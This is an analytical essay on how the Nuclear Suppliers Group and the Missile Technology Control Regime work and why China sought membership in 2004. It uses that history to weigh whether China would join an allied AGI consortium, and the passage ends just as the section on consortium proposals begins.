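# Restraint regimes, capability-pooling clubs and the incentive for rival powers to join

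## The two kinds of club and the argument built on their difference

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that agree on common limits to what they sell. The NSG sets guidelines for exports of nuclear and nuclear-related goods, and the MTCR does the same for missiles, drones and their parts. China applied to join both in 2004. Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* dates its formal NSG application to 26 January, and the group admitted it that May. China applied to the MTCR in July, but the members could not agree on admitting it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, and it is still not a member.

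At first sight, it is strange that China wanted to join these clubs, because other states had written the rules, partly with China in mind. The Soviet Union, a founder of the NSG, had supplied China with nuclear technology from 1955 and broken off cooperation in 1961, three years before the first Chinese nuclear test. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) links Moscow's interest in policing nuclear trade to that experience. The seven big Western-aligned economies founded the MTCR, and their controls covered sales to China as well as to anyone else. When China sold Saudi Arabia tens of missiles with a range of 3,000 km in 1988, the uproar helped strengthen the regime, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

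The episode is relevant to AI governance because, if China sought to join clubs that its rivals had built, it might one day seek to join a consortium of US allies building very advanced AI. Some argue that it would not, because a supplier regime and such a consortium are different kinds of club and offer newcomers different things. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what membership of a supplier regime involves in practice.

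### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion, and Canada and the United States accused it of diverting the material from peaceful use. The next year seven supplier countries (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in London to tighten the terms of nuclear trade. Its founders included two adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Hibbs finds that they cooperated in running the group throughout the Cold War. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, then did not meet again until 1991. It now has 48 member governments.

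The group describes its rules in a document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that material is not going into weapons, and calls these checks "safeguards". The group's guidelines come with two control lists. The Trigger List covers things made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and the technology behind them. It is called that because selling a listed item triggers safeguards in the buyer's country. The Dual-Use List, which dates from 1992, covers industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme. Members added it after discovering that Iraq had been buying uncontrolled equipment and using it to make controlled equipment.

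The rule with the greatest commercial effect, the "full-scope safeguards" condition, also dates from 1992. It covers sales to every state except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. NSG members should sell Trigger List items to a state it covers only if that state has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, present and future. The condition therefore excludes countries that run an uninspected weapons programme beside a civilian one, as India and Pakistan do, even if they allow inspection of the plant that will use the goods.

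The condition has gaps. An earlier text of the guidelines, which the IAEA published, allows sales essential to the safety of existing plants. It also exempts contracts that predate the rule or, for a country that adopted the guidelines later, contracts that predate its adoption of them. In 2008 the members also made an exception for India.

Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group licenses its own exporters under its own law. The group does not approve or block sales, and its guidelines are not legally binding. A government that refuses to license a dual-use export notifies the other members, and according to the group, they then do not approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused. A buyer refused by one member should therefore find it harder to buy from another. The group has no treaty, secretariat or budget (Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork),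 and according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, it has no formal means of enforcing compliance.

Decisions need consensus, including decisions to admit a new member. Governments considering an applicant look at whether it can supply listed items, follows the guidelines, has a working export-control law, belongs to and complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and supports non-proliferation efforts generally. These are factors to weigh, so an applicant that meets them all can still be turned down.

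### How the missile regime works

The MTCR began with talks in 1983 and went public in April 1987. Its founders were Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it has since grown to 35 members. Its central threshold is the ability to carry 500 kilograms a distance of 300 kilometres. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, reports how Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained these figures. Five hundred kilograms is roughly the weight of a crude nuclear weapon, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where anyone thought a nuclear war likely.

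A complete rocket or drone that can meet both figures falls into Category I, along with its major subsystems. Space launchers count too, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" any export in this category, whatever the buyer's purpose, and do not authorise the export of factories for making such systems. Category II holds lesser components, dual-use goods and some smaller systems, which governments judge case by case. In 1992 and 1993 the members widened the regime's purpose to cover the delivery of chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, and extended the presumption of denial to any missile that the exporting government believes is intended to deliver such weapons.

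The MTCR operates much like the NSG. It works by consensus, without a treaty or a secretariat, and France circulates the documents. Under its "no-undercut" policy, a member must consult before exporting a listed item that another member has refused to sell, which keeps competitors from taking advantage of the refusal. The MTCR has no verification system. A government that doubts another's conduct raises the matter with it directly, and the guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

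### What a member gives up and what it gets

Membership costs suppliers particular sales to particular buyers, and those sales can be large. After the NSG lifted its ban on nuclear trade with India in 2008, the American firm Westinghouse negotiated the outlines of a deal for six reactors there. Hibbs puts the deal at perhaps more than $20 billion, which gives some idea of what the ban had been costing suppliers. On the missile side, Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, describes Washington's decision to review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. She cites a Reuters report that the change could release more than 100 MQ-9 drones for sale to Saudi Arabia.

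The same case shows how soft the obligation is. The United States, the regime's most ardent member by NTI's account, changed its reading of the rules unilaterally and said openly that it wanted to compete with Turkey and China. Russia had done something similar in the NSG in 2001, when it sold India reactor fuel under the safety exception although nearly all other members thought the sale broke the guidelines. Russia stopped supplying the fuel in 2004, resumed in 2006 and met little opposition the second time. So a member does give up something real, but it decides for itself how much and can take some of it back.

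The clearest evidence of what membership brings is the position of states that follow the rules without belonging, because whatever a member has and they lack comes from the club itself. Both regimes invite any country to adopt their guidelines unilaterally. A state that does so for nuclear exports forgoes the same sales as a member but, according to the IAEA document, acquires "no rights or privileges" in return. China is in a similar position on missiles, having agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines without being a member.

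One such thing is a share in making the rules. Members revise the control lists, decide on exceptions and choose new members, and because they work by consensus each of them holds a veto. Italy used its veto in 2015 to keep India out of the MTCR and let India in the following year after the two struck a deal. China has used its own in the NSG to keep India out since 2016. A veto has limits, though, because it binds the club and not the governments in it. When Russia blocked additions to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a sister regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, a growing number of states and the European Union adopted the controls anyway, as SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

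Members also learn who has tried to buy what, which sales other governments have refused, and how those governments stop suspect shipments. Governments have taken access to this information seriously from the beginning. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, advised against enlarging the NSG because a larger group would give the Soviet Union a direct view of Western suppliers' dealings with their Western customers.

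Recognition is harder to measure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, suggests that MTCR membership confers international legitimacy and may help a state legitimise its existing long-range missiles by showing that it handles the technology responsibly. One NSG participant told Hibbs that India would list membership first among its credentials when it campaigned for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Outsiders often view the same exclusivity less favourably. Many NPT parties without nuclear weapons called the NSG a "cartel", and an article in SpaceNews described the MTCR as both a cartel and a club of responsible exporters.

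Membership does not bring technology. The MTCR's members have stated that membership does not entitle a state to obtain technology from another member or oblige it to supply any. The NSG's guidelines apply to sales between members as well as to sales to non-members.

Some entrants have also received other benefits. Hibbs reports that the United States arranged side payments to persuade prospective NSG members to conform to the regime's aims. A side payment is a benefit outside the club's own purpose, such as trade access or the lifting of sanctions, given to win a state's agreement. Similarly, under American law, a state that pledges to Washington to follow the MTCR guidelines, as Israel has, gains exemption from certain US sanctions without joining the MTCR. These benefits come from a powerful member but are easy to mistake for benefits of the club itself.

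### Restraint regimes and capability-pooling clubs

In a restraint regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) or the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), members each agree not to do something they could profit from. In a capability-pooling club, members combine money, talent or technology to build something and keep control of it, or of its best uses, among themselves. States that agreed not to sell rocket engines would be a restraint regime, while states that designed a rocket together and kept the launches for themselves would be a capability-pooling club.

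Real clubs are harder to classify. The MTCR restrains its leading members' exports but also preserves their advantage. It limits what members sell but mostly not what they own, and Spector observes that it has rarely constrained the missile forces of the major nuclear powers. The United States, which kept its own missiles, in several past cases made its support for an applicant conditional on the applicant scrapping its Category I systems. It also required South Africa to end its satellite-launcher programme. A government facing such demands could fairly say that the restraint falls mainly on countries other than the leading members, and that the club exists to protect those members' lead.

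The MTCR is still a restraint regime. Its members did not build their missiles through it, and a state that joins gets no share in anyone else's. Britain acquired Polaris and Trident missiles from the United States, but it bought them from an ally and did not receive them as a right of membership. The definition depends on what members undertake to do, and a club can preserve a lead without pooling anything. The practical test is whether a new member would share in something the members have built together, and the MTCR has nothing of that kind to share.

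A pool that forbids outside work is harder to classify. Suppose several governments jointly build an AI system and each promises to do no frontier training, meaning the training of models at least as capable as the best in existence, anywhere else. Each member has given up a profitable national project, so the club meets the definition of a restraint regime as well as that of a capability-pooling club. It meets both because it combines two agreements, a joint project and a ban on other frontier training, and either could exist without the other. It is reasonable to call the combination a capability-pooling club as long as the members share the product and outsiders do not, but the ban could have a wider membership than the laboratory, since a rival could sign it without joining the project.

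### The argument about an AGI consortium

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. An AGI consortium is a project to build AGI that several governments jointly fund and oversee. Governments might want one because the computing power and staff are very expensive, or because they would rather share control of AGI than see a single country or company hold it. Membership would matter greatly because whoever controlled AGI could apply it to weapons design, intelligence work and further AI research as readily as to ordinary business. Proposals differ over who would belong, and the argument concerns a consortium that includes the United States and its allies but excludes China.

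It can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Supplier regimes asked their members to forgo certain sales, and gave them status and a voice in the rules.
2. Status and voice drew China in.
3. A consortium of allies would concentrate capability among its members instead.
4. A club that does this leaves a rival no reason to join.

Therefore China will stay out of the consortium, or build a bloc of its own.

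Anyone hopeful about Chinese membership can cite the precedent of 2004, when China joined a rival's club. But according to premises 1 and 2, China joined for benefits that a consortium would not supply. Only premises 3 and 4 directly concern how China would respond to an AGI project, and somebody who thought status had little to do with China's decision in 2004 could still accept both.

Premise 4 needs some interpretation because, read literally, it is odd: a share in AGI would surely be worth more to China than a seat at an annual meeting on export lists. An outsider's incentive to join a club is what it gains by entering minus what it must give up. The premise requires this incentive to be zero or below for China, which could happen in at least two ways. The allies might be willing to offer China only a form of membership with no real share in the system, so that it had little to gain.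 Or they might offer a real share on conditions that China would refuse, such as closing its own frontier projects or opening them to foreign inspectors.

The conclusion also depends on China's outside option, meaning what it could get by staying out, including by building its own version or its own club. A country with no prospect of developing AGI alone might accept quite poor terms, but one that expected to develop it by itself a year later would want much better ones.

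## Why China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the missile regime

There is some truth in the argument's first two premises, that the supplier regimes offered China status and a voice in the rules and that these attracted it. But in the same years American officials were also offering China reactors, satellite launches and relief from sanctions, and they usually wanted export controls in exchange. China had also passed up a chance to join the NSG in the mid-1990s, when it could have had much the same status and voice.

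### From hostility to application

In the 1960s the Chinese government thought the spread of nuclear weapons was good, at least among socialist countries. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials, quotes Zhou Enlai as saying in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. When the NPT appeared in 1968, the *People's Daily* called it collusion between the superpowers. China grew more cautious after testing its own bomb, and reportedly refused to help Egypt and Libya get one. But in the 1980s it sold uranium or heavy water without safeguards to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and India, and it probably gave Pakistan a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium.

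China then joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992. In 1997 it published nuclear export controls with a list that matched the NSG's, and it joined the Zangger Committee, an informal group of suppliers that works out what the NPT requires of exporters. The committee does not demand full-scope safeguards, so its members can sell a reactor to a country like Pakistan as long as inspectors can visit that reactor.

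China moved more slowly on missiles, mostly by making promises to Washington. It objected on principle that the MTCR restricts missiles but ignores combat aircraft, which can deliver the same weapons (Rasmussen 2007, *Chinese Missile Technology Control*). The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over M-11 missiles for Pakistan and lifted them the next year, when China promised to respect the regime's limits. It imposed new sanctions in 1993, after reports that China had sent Pakistan 34 complete M-11s.

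According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (October 2004), China defended that sale by citing the M-11's advertised range of 280 kilometres, which was 20 kilometres under the threshold. American experts answered that the missile could fly the extra distance with a slightly smaller payload. In October 1994 China gave way and agreed to judge a missile by its "inherent capability", meaning how far it could fly with a 500-kilogram payload, whatever range the maker advertised. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published missile export rules modelled on the MTCR's.

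Most of these steps had an American counterpart. The table puts them side by side, using the accounts of Medeiros, Zaborsky and Rasmussen.

| Year | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | Joined the IAEA and promised to require safeguards on its nuclear exports | Agreed to nuclear cooperation, but held back exports |
| 1992 | Promised to respect the MTCR's limits | Lifted the 1991 sanctions |
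| 1994 | Accepted the "inherent capability" test | Lifted the 1993 sanctions and agreed to promote eventual Chinese membership of the MTCR |
| 1997 | Published nuclear export controls, joined the Zangger Committee and promised Iran no new nuclear projects | Cleared the way for nuclear exports to China |
| 2000 | Promised not to help others build nuclear-capable missiles | Waived sanctions for past transfers and agreed to discuss new satellite launches |

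China's approaches to the two clubs overlapped. In September 2003 its foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to the MTCR's chairman that China was ready to "positively consider" membership. MTCR officials held talks with the Chinese in Paris in February 2004 and in Beijing in June, and the NSG admitted China between the two rounds. In July a Chinese vice foreign minister said China was willing to join the MTCR. China applied that month, though Zaborsky, writing in October, believed a formal application was still to come.

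The MTCR's members met in Seoul that October and could not agree on admitting China. An American official said of the Chinese, "They're not there yet," according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. The members also did not invite ten other countries that had hoped to join. In Madrid in September 2005, they decided not to consider China's application. Russia and Britain gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, but every member thought China still had to do more to stop sensitive shipments.

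### Image and status

China's motives for wanting to join are harder to establish than its actions, because most of the evidence about them comes from American officials and outside analysts. In public, Chinese officials talked about responsibility. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes a white paper of December 2003 in which the government presented itself as a power representing the interests of the developing world and promised to put its export controls on a legal footing. The claim to represent developing countries was slightly awkward, because many of them called the group a cartel, as China itself had long done. Still, the white paper suggests that the government cared about its reputation with several audiences at once.

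American officials believed this concern was real. Ten days before China's admission, Wolf, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, told Congress that China greatly wanted to take part in the nuclear non-proliferation regime (*China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, 2004). Medeiros also finds that in the years after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Beijing joined non-proliferation agreements partly to repair its image. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) reports that between 2006 and 2013 several Chinese academics recommended stronger export controls as a way to win international acceptance and respect.

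One problem with this evidence is that any government joining a non-proliferation club will say it is being responsible, whatever its reasons. China's response to the Hague Code of Conduct is more informative, because joining would have brought it recognition but little else. The Code, created in 2002, asks states to be open about their ballistic missile programmes and aims to include every country. It had 143 subscribers by 2021. China took part in the drafting and voted for UN resolutions supporting the Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, but it never joined, and from 2010 it abstained. Bondaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to secrecy about its missile forces and a wish to avoid limits on them.

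Signing a code open to almost any state would have brought China some easy respectability, but China declined because signing required disclosure. It may still have cared about status, since such a code confers little distinction, whereas the NSG had about 40 members in 2004 and chose them by consensus. But China weighed status against the drawbacks of joining, and sometimes decided against joining.

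### A voice in the rules

The best-known statement of this motive comes from Wolf's testimony to the House Committee on International Relations, published as *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, asked Wolf what China would get out of joining. Wolf mentioned the position China aspired to in the world and its continued cooperation with NSG members on civil nuclear power. But he thought the most important thing for China was to belong to the group that was the "principal rule setter" for nuclear trade.

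Ackerman pressed Wolf on whether the administration had analysed China's motives, and Wolf replied that he could not answer for China. His remark about rule-setting is therefore a guess by a well-informed official who was trying to win support for a decision. It is weak evidence for a premise that so much of the argument depends on.

A better reason to take the motive seriously is that China was already following the NSG's rules. Wolf told the committee that in 1997 an American negotiator, Dick Stratford, urged the Chinese to save themselves trouble by adopting the group's dual-use list, which the IAEA had already translated into Chinese. The Chinese said they could not slavishly copy what others had done, but the list they published the following spring matched the NSG's entries "right down to the indentations". A country in that position gives up fairly little by joining and gains a say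 in the next revision.

The group's rules were also about to change in 2004. President Bush wanted it to ban further transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to supply Trigger List goods only to countries that accepted more intrusive IAEA inspections. A country planning a large nuclear industry had good reason to want a say in these changes. However, when the United States told China that it supported Chinese membership, it added that it expected China to support both proposals.

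China has found its say in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decisions useful since it joined in 2004, most obviously for keeping India out. But this does not mean Chinese leaders foresaw that use when they joined, as India was not yet a candidate.

### American reactors

American companies could not sell reactors to China without a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries. Sources differ on its date. Wolf says it entered into force in December 1985, but that Congress had barred exports under it until the president certified that China's non-proliferation record was good enough. Successive presidents would not certify this, and exports became possible only in 1998, the year Zaborsky gives for the agreement itself.

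Medeiros lists four conditions that the United States set for nuclear cooperation with China. China had to end its help to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear facilities and weapons programme, join a multilateral export control group, build a working system of nuclear export controls, and curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran. It met all four between May 1996 and the summit between Presidents Clinton and Jiang in October 1997. The Iran condition was the hardest because it went beyond anything the NPT required. To meet it, China cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant to Iran.

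The second condition is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because it made membership of a supplier club an explicit requirement for access to American nuclear technology. Washington let China choose between the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, and China chose the committee.

Zaborsky reports that in 2004 senior State Department officials still meant to tie nuclear cooperation to China's export record and its NSG membership. China planned to spend up to $35 billion over a decade on 30 power reactors and would soon invite foreign bids. In September 2003 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on how each would guarantee that it would not pass on nuclear technology it received without the supplier's consent. American companies needed this agreement to sell technology as well as parts. Vice President Cheney discussed reactors in Beijing in April 2004, six weeks before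 China joined the NSG.

There are two good objections. First, China did not need the NSG to buy reactors. The full-scope safeguards condition does not cover sales to China, which had already bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia. Only access to the American market was at stake, and only because Washington chose to make the connection. Second, Medeiros doubts that reactors were the main attraction even in 1997. By then China was scaling back its nuclear power plans and struggling to integrate the foreign designs it already had, and its nuclear industry had mixed feelings about the agreement. He concludes, partly from interviews at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, that Jiang wanted a successful summit and a better relationship with Washington, and that the Americans wanted nuclear concessions in return.

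That second objection is weaker for 2004, because China's reactor-building plans had grown again by then. It also replaces reactors with another motive that isn't status or a voice in the club. If Medeiros is right, China accepted restraint in exchange for a better relationship with the United States, which brought it export markets, technology and investment as well as prestige.

Wolf told the committee that the prospect of reactor sales had played no part in the American decision to support China. His statement is not evidence of China's own motive.

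### Satellite launches, the space station and sanctions

China's incentives to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) were mostly about space. Zaborsky thought the most obvious were new technology and a part in space projects closed to non-members. A January 1995 agreement had allowed China to launch 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by 2001, and China wanted that business back. It also hoped to join the International Space Station, having put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003.

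The United States had offered this trade before. In the 1990s the Clinton administration used shares of the satellite launch market to encourage missile restraint in Russia, Ukraine and China. According to a later SpaceNews article by Zaborsky, Clinton's National Security Council suggested in March 1998 expanding space cooperation with China, waiving sanctions on launches of American satellites and bringing China into the MTCR, in return for effective missile export controls. The proposal failed, and Congress approved no satellite sales to China after 1998.

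A smaller deal followed in November 2000. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S*, Washington agreed, in return for China's new missile pledge, to lift sanctions and consider licences for Chinese companies to launch American satellites. In September 2001, after further transfers to Pakistan, Washington imposed sanctions again and the launch talks stopped. Washington had told China more than once that missile controls were the way back to the launch market, so China had good reason to think so when it approached the MTCR in 2003.

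China had less reason to expect that joining the MTCR would help its space industry. Brazil had joined hoping for space technology, and the United States had then pressed it to curb its launcher programme. Boeing paid a $10 million fine for improperly transferring technology to Russian and Ukrainian partners in a launch venture, although both countries were members. American officials were also unenthusiastic about Chinese participation in the space station. Zaborsky's list is an outside analyst's account of what China might gain, and he does not quote a Chinese official saying that launches were the reason for applying. He adds another possible inducement, recognition as a market economy, which would have helped Chinese exporters fight anti-dumping duties.

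Relief from sanctions is a plausible motive for China's promises but a weaker one for its applications to join the regimes. According to SpaceNews, Chinese companies received 80 of the 115 penalties that the State Department imposed on foreign companies between January 2001 and April 2005. Rasmussen notes that a two-year import ban on NORINCO, a large state arms manufacturer, affected more than $100 million of trade a year. But most of the other firms did no business with Americans and had little to lose. China also obtained its waivers in 1992, 1994 and 2000 by making promises, without joining either regime.

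The United States continued to sanction Chinese companies while China was applying to the missile regime. It penalised eight in the weeks before the Seoul meeting, and China's Foreign Ministry complained that such "wrong practices" would not help cooperation. Later that year, after another round of sanctions, NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States refused, but the offer shows how export controls had become something to bargain with.

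### China's own fear of proliferation

China might also have joined because it shared the clubs' goal of limiting proliferation. There is a decent case for this on the nuclear side. Chinese leaders worried in the 1970s that Japan would build a bomb, and by the 2000s they were hosting talks to end a nuclear crisis in North Korea, on their border. Wolf told the committee he thought Beijing saw the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat. Medeiros finds that support for nuclear non-proliferation had become widespread among Chinese officials and specialists by the late 1990s.

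Despite its concern about nuclear weapons in its neighbourhood, China helped Pakistan build them, presumably because Pakistan's were aimed at India. Fear of proliferation explains why China wanted other countries' exports controlled better than it explains why China would accept limits on its own.

Belief in nonproliferation hardly explains why China applied to the MTCR in 2004. Medeiros found in 2002 that few Chinese policymakers regarded missiles as uniquely dangerous or accepted the regime as an international norm. Many saw their missile pledges as political favours to the United States and tied them to American arms sales to Taiwan. The application seems more likely to have had other purposes than to reflect a rapid change of opinion in Beijing, given that Chinese firms went on supplying Iran and Pakistan.

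### How scholars weigh pressure against socialisation

In *Reluctant Restraint*, a later book on the subject of his thesis, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a significant and enduring role in changing Chinese policy. According to the thesis, the United States used rewards and penalties throughout, but their effect depended on whether Chinese officials accepted the norm in question, whether the government could enforce its own rules, and what other foreign policy goals it had at the time.

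He separates changes that China would probably not have made without American intervention from changes already under way, which the United States only sped up or broadened. Most of the successes were of the second kind. When Washington forced a change that China had resisted, as with missiles, China complied poorly.

Johnston, in *Social States*, puts more weight on what happens to diplomats inside institutions. He studied Chinese officials between 1980 and 2000 in several security forums, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the negotiations on the nuclear test ban. He examines three processes, in which newcomers mimic established members, conform because they care about approval and disapproval, or are persuaded by others. He found that regular contact made Chinese officials more cooperative and more willing to accept limits on their own country.

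Neither Medeiros's nor Johnston's main evidence covers the 2004 applications. Medeiros finished his thesis in 2002, and Johnston's cases include neither the NSG nor the MTCR. Johnston also starts by asking, as Ambrosetti (2009) explains in a French review, why a rising power would join arms control bodies that do not increase its relative power and may constrain it. This is less puzzling for the supplier regimes, because Washington had attached material rewards to them. A theory of socialisation is therefore less useful here than in cases with few other explanations.

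The two accounts are largely compatible. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, note that in the 1990s China signed three major treaties that it had denounced for years. American pressure gave China reasons to enter such negotiations, which required Chinese specialists, and many of those specialists came to see some value in the rules. The copied dual-use list looks like mimicry, but it also met a deadline for American nuclear cooperation. Wolf combined the two ideas when he told Congress that regular exposure to the views of 40 other countries "can only help".

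The Arms Control Association was less charitable in 2005, describing Chinese compliance as "bargain-embedded", legalistic, narrow and mostly tactical. But it also identified a motive beyond any single bargain. China wanted foreign investment in advanced industries, and foreign companies and governments would be more willing to send their best technology to a country that could keep it from leaking. If so, good export controls would themselves help China acquire capability, and joining the NSG was a way to advertise them.

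### The two applications compared

China's 2004 applications to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime come close to a natural experiment. The two clubs worked in much the same way, and China had previously attacked both as instruments of Western advantage. It applied to them within months of each other, but only the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it.

The biggest difference between the two applications was China's record. Before it applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China had wound down nuclear cooperation with Iran and, as far as Washington could tell, had stopped the transfers that had once caused alarm. Its missile export rules were good on paper, but shipments to Iran and Pakistan continued. The Commerce Ministry had seven people to license every dual-use export with a possible weapons application. In 2018, Spector still attributed the stalled application to weak implementation.

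Members of the two regimes also had different concerns about admitting China. China had been a recognised nuclear-weapon state for decades, so admitting it to the NSG did not risk creating a new one. But satellite launchers and long-range missiles have much in common, and Zaborsky reports concern in Washington that MTCR membership would ease the flow of rocket technology to China's military. After three failed launches in the 1990s, the American satellite makers Hughes and Loral had already given Chinese engineers rocket design information without a licence, and a congressional inquiry concluded that it had probably reached the missile programme. The MTCR's guidelines do not entitle members to technology, but opponents of Chinese entry expected membership to make it harder to refuse China's requests.

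Comparing the two cases helps explain why members admit an applicant, but it is much less useful for explaining why China applied, because China applied to both regimes. Each offered status and technology together, reactors in one case and launches in the other, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The two applications were not independent either, since success at the NSG in May may have encouraged the approach to the MTCR in July. Because the MTCR never made China an offer, we also do not know what China would have given up to join.

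Comparing China's decisions on the NSG in 1995 and 2004 is more revealing. American negotiators suggested membership to China in 1995. Joining then would have given China much the same status and voice as in 2004, yet it chose the Zangger Committee instead. Wolf thought this was obviously because China was building a reactor for Pakistan, and NSG membership would have obstructed that trade. By 2002 Chinese officials were asking how the group treated existing contracts, and they asked again in autumn 2003. By the time China joined, it had a second Pakistani reactor ready to proceed under the exemption for such contracts.

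So either the requirements of membership had become less demanding between the two dates, or China had found a way around them. The benefits had also changed, with more reactors in prospect and warmer relations with Washington, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirements. But it does rule out the simple version of premise 2, in which status and voice were enough to make China join whatever the requirements were.

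Rejection by the MTCR seems to have worsened Chinese opinion of the regime. *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2011, still credited the regime with a "certain positive role" and acknowledged that China had borrowed its guidelines. Bondaz and colleagues find that the failed bid made Chinese experts more cynical, and they quote one who wrote in 2012 that the regime mainly served Western countries. Disappointment cannot be the whole explanation, though, since they find similar cynicism about the NSG, which had admitted China.

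### What the NSG got, and the reactors for Pakistan

China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group brought a major supplier under the full-scope safeguards condition. In its application, China promised to follow the group's guidelines and to write the condition into Chinese law. Members that had worried China would be a spoiler were at first relieved. After sixteen months, Zaborsky observed that they had no regrets and that China had been rather cooperative. Membership also led China and the United States to begin technical exchanges on nuclear exports. The two countries had no real equivalent for missiles.

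The second reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, counted against this. China announced the deal in early May 2004, about three weeks before its admission. The full-scope safeguards condition would have barred China from making a new agreement of this kind as a member, but China replied that the agreement came first. Wolf accepted this, saying that Washington would have preferred no such sale but had long known of the plan, that the IAEA would inspect the reactor, and that the group's rules permitted it.

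Members of Congress were skeptical. Henry Hyde, the committee's Republican chairman, called China "one of the principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology and wondered whether it had sincerely changed. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, worried that China would later present new reactors as follow-ons to the old contract, and wanted the contract's exact scope in writing before China was admitted. Ackerman asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he was not aware that anyone had asked for it. Ackerman compared this to letting in a visitor who claims to have a warrant without asking to see it. The administration had requested "full information" and was waiting for a reply.

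Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons proliferation, raised a broader objection, asking what China was giving up by joining if it could go on supplying Pakistan. The objection is overstated, since China had by then stopped its sales to Iran and accepted limits on sales everywhere else. But Pakistan was the customer that mattered most, and China gave up very little there.

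Lantos was right to worry. By April 2005 Pakistani officials were telling reporters that China wanted to build more reactors, and China went on to build two more at Chashma and two larger ones at Karachi. Wolf had predicted poorly when he assured the committee that China, unlike Russia, had no nuclear supply relationships to protect inside the group. The group's rules gave members few ways to respond to China's reactor sales, and the exception they made for India in 2008 weakened their case for strictness over Pakistan.

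China's wider record is also mixed. The Wisconsin Project still counts Chinese entities among the sources of nuclear and missile items for countries of concern. In much of that trade, companies evade Chinese rules or the government does not enforce them very hard. Joining a club that leaves enforcement to each government was unlikely to fix either problem.

### Whether status and voice are enough

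Premise 1 is accurate about the clubs themselves, but it omits the incentives the United States offered alongside them, which already included access to capability. From 1985 onwards Washington used nuclear technology, launch contracts and sanctions to influence Chinese export policy, and in 1997 it made membership of a supplier group a condition of nuclear trade.

Premise 2 is too strong. The most defensible version is that status and a voice may have been enough for China to take the last step into the NSG, once earlier bargains with Washington had brought its export rules into line and the exemption for existing contracts had covered its nuclear deals with Pakistan. Status and a voice were not enough in 1995. The evidence for a material motive is stronger for the MTCR, because China showed little sign of believing in the regime's purpose when it applied and had long traded missile pledges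 for satellite launches and sanctions waivers.

If China came to the supplier regimes partly for technology, an AGI consortium with more technology to offer would not obviously be less attractive to it, so this history supports the consortium's critics less than they might expect. It does not support the optimists much either, because the United States offered China commercial reactors and launch contracts, set conditions on their use and could withdraw them. Where the United States thought that cooperation would improve Chinese missiles, it preferred to keep China out.

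## What an AGI consortium would pool and what it would offer China

The argument's third premise is that a consortium of allies would pool its members' capability, whereas the supplier regimes asked their members to give up sales. No AGI consortium exists, so we can only check this against proposals, which differ on China's role. In one, China is a possible co-founder. In another, it could buy shares. In the most detailed, it would be invited to join as a junior member if it stopped training its own frontier models.

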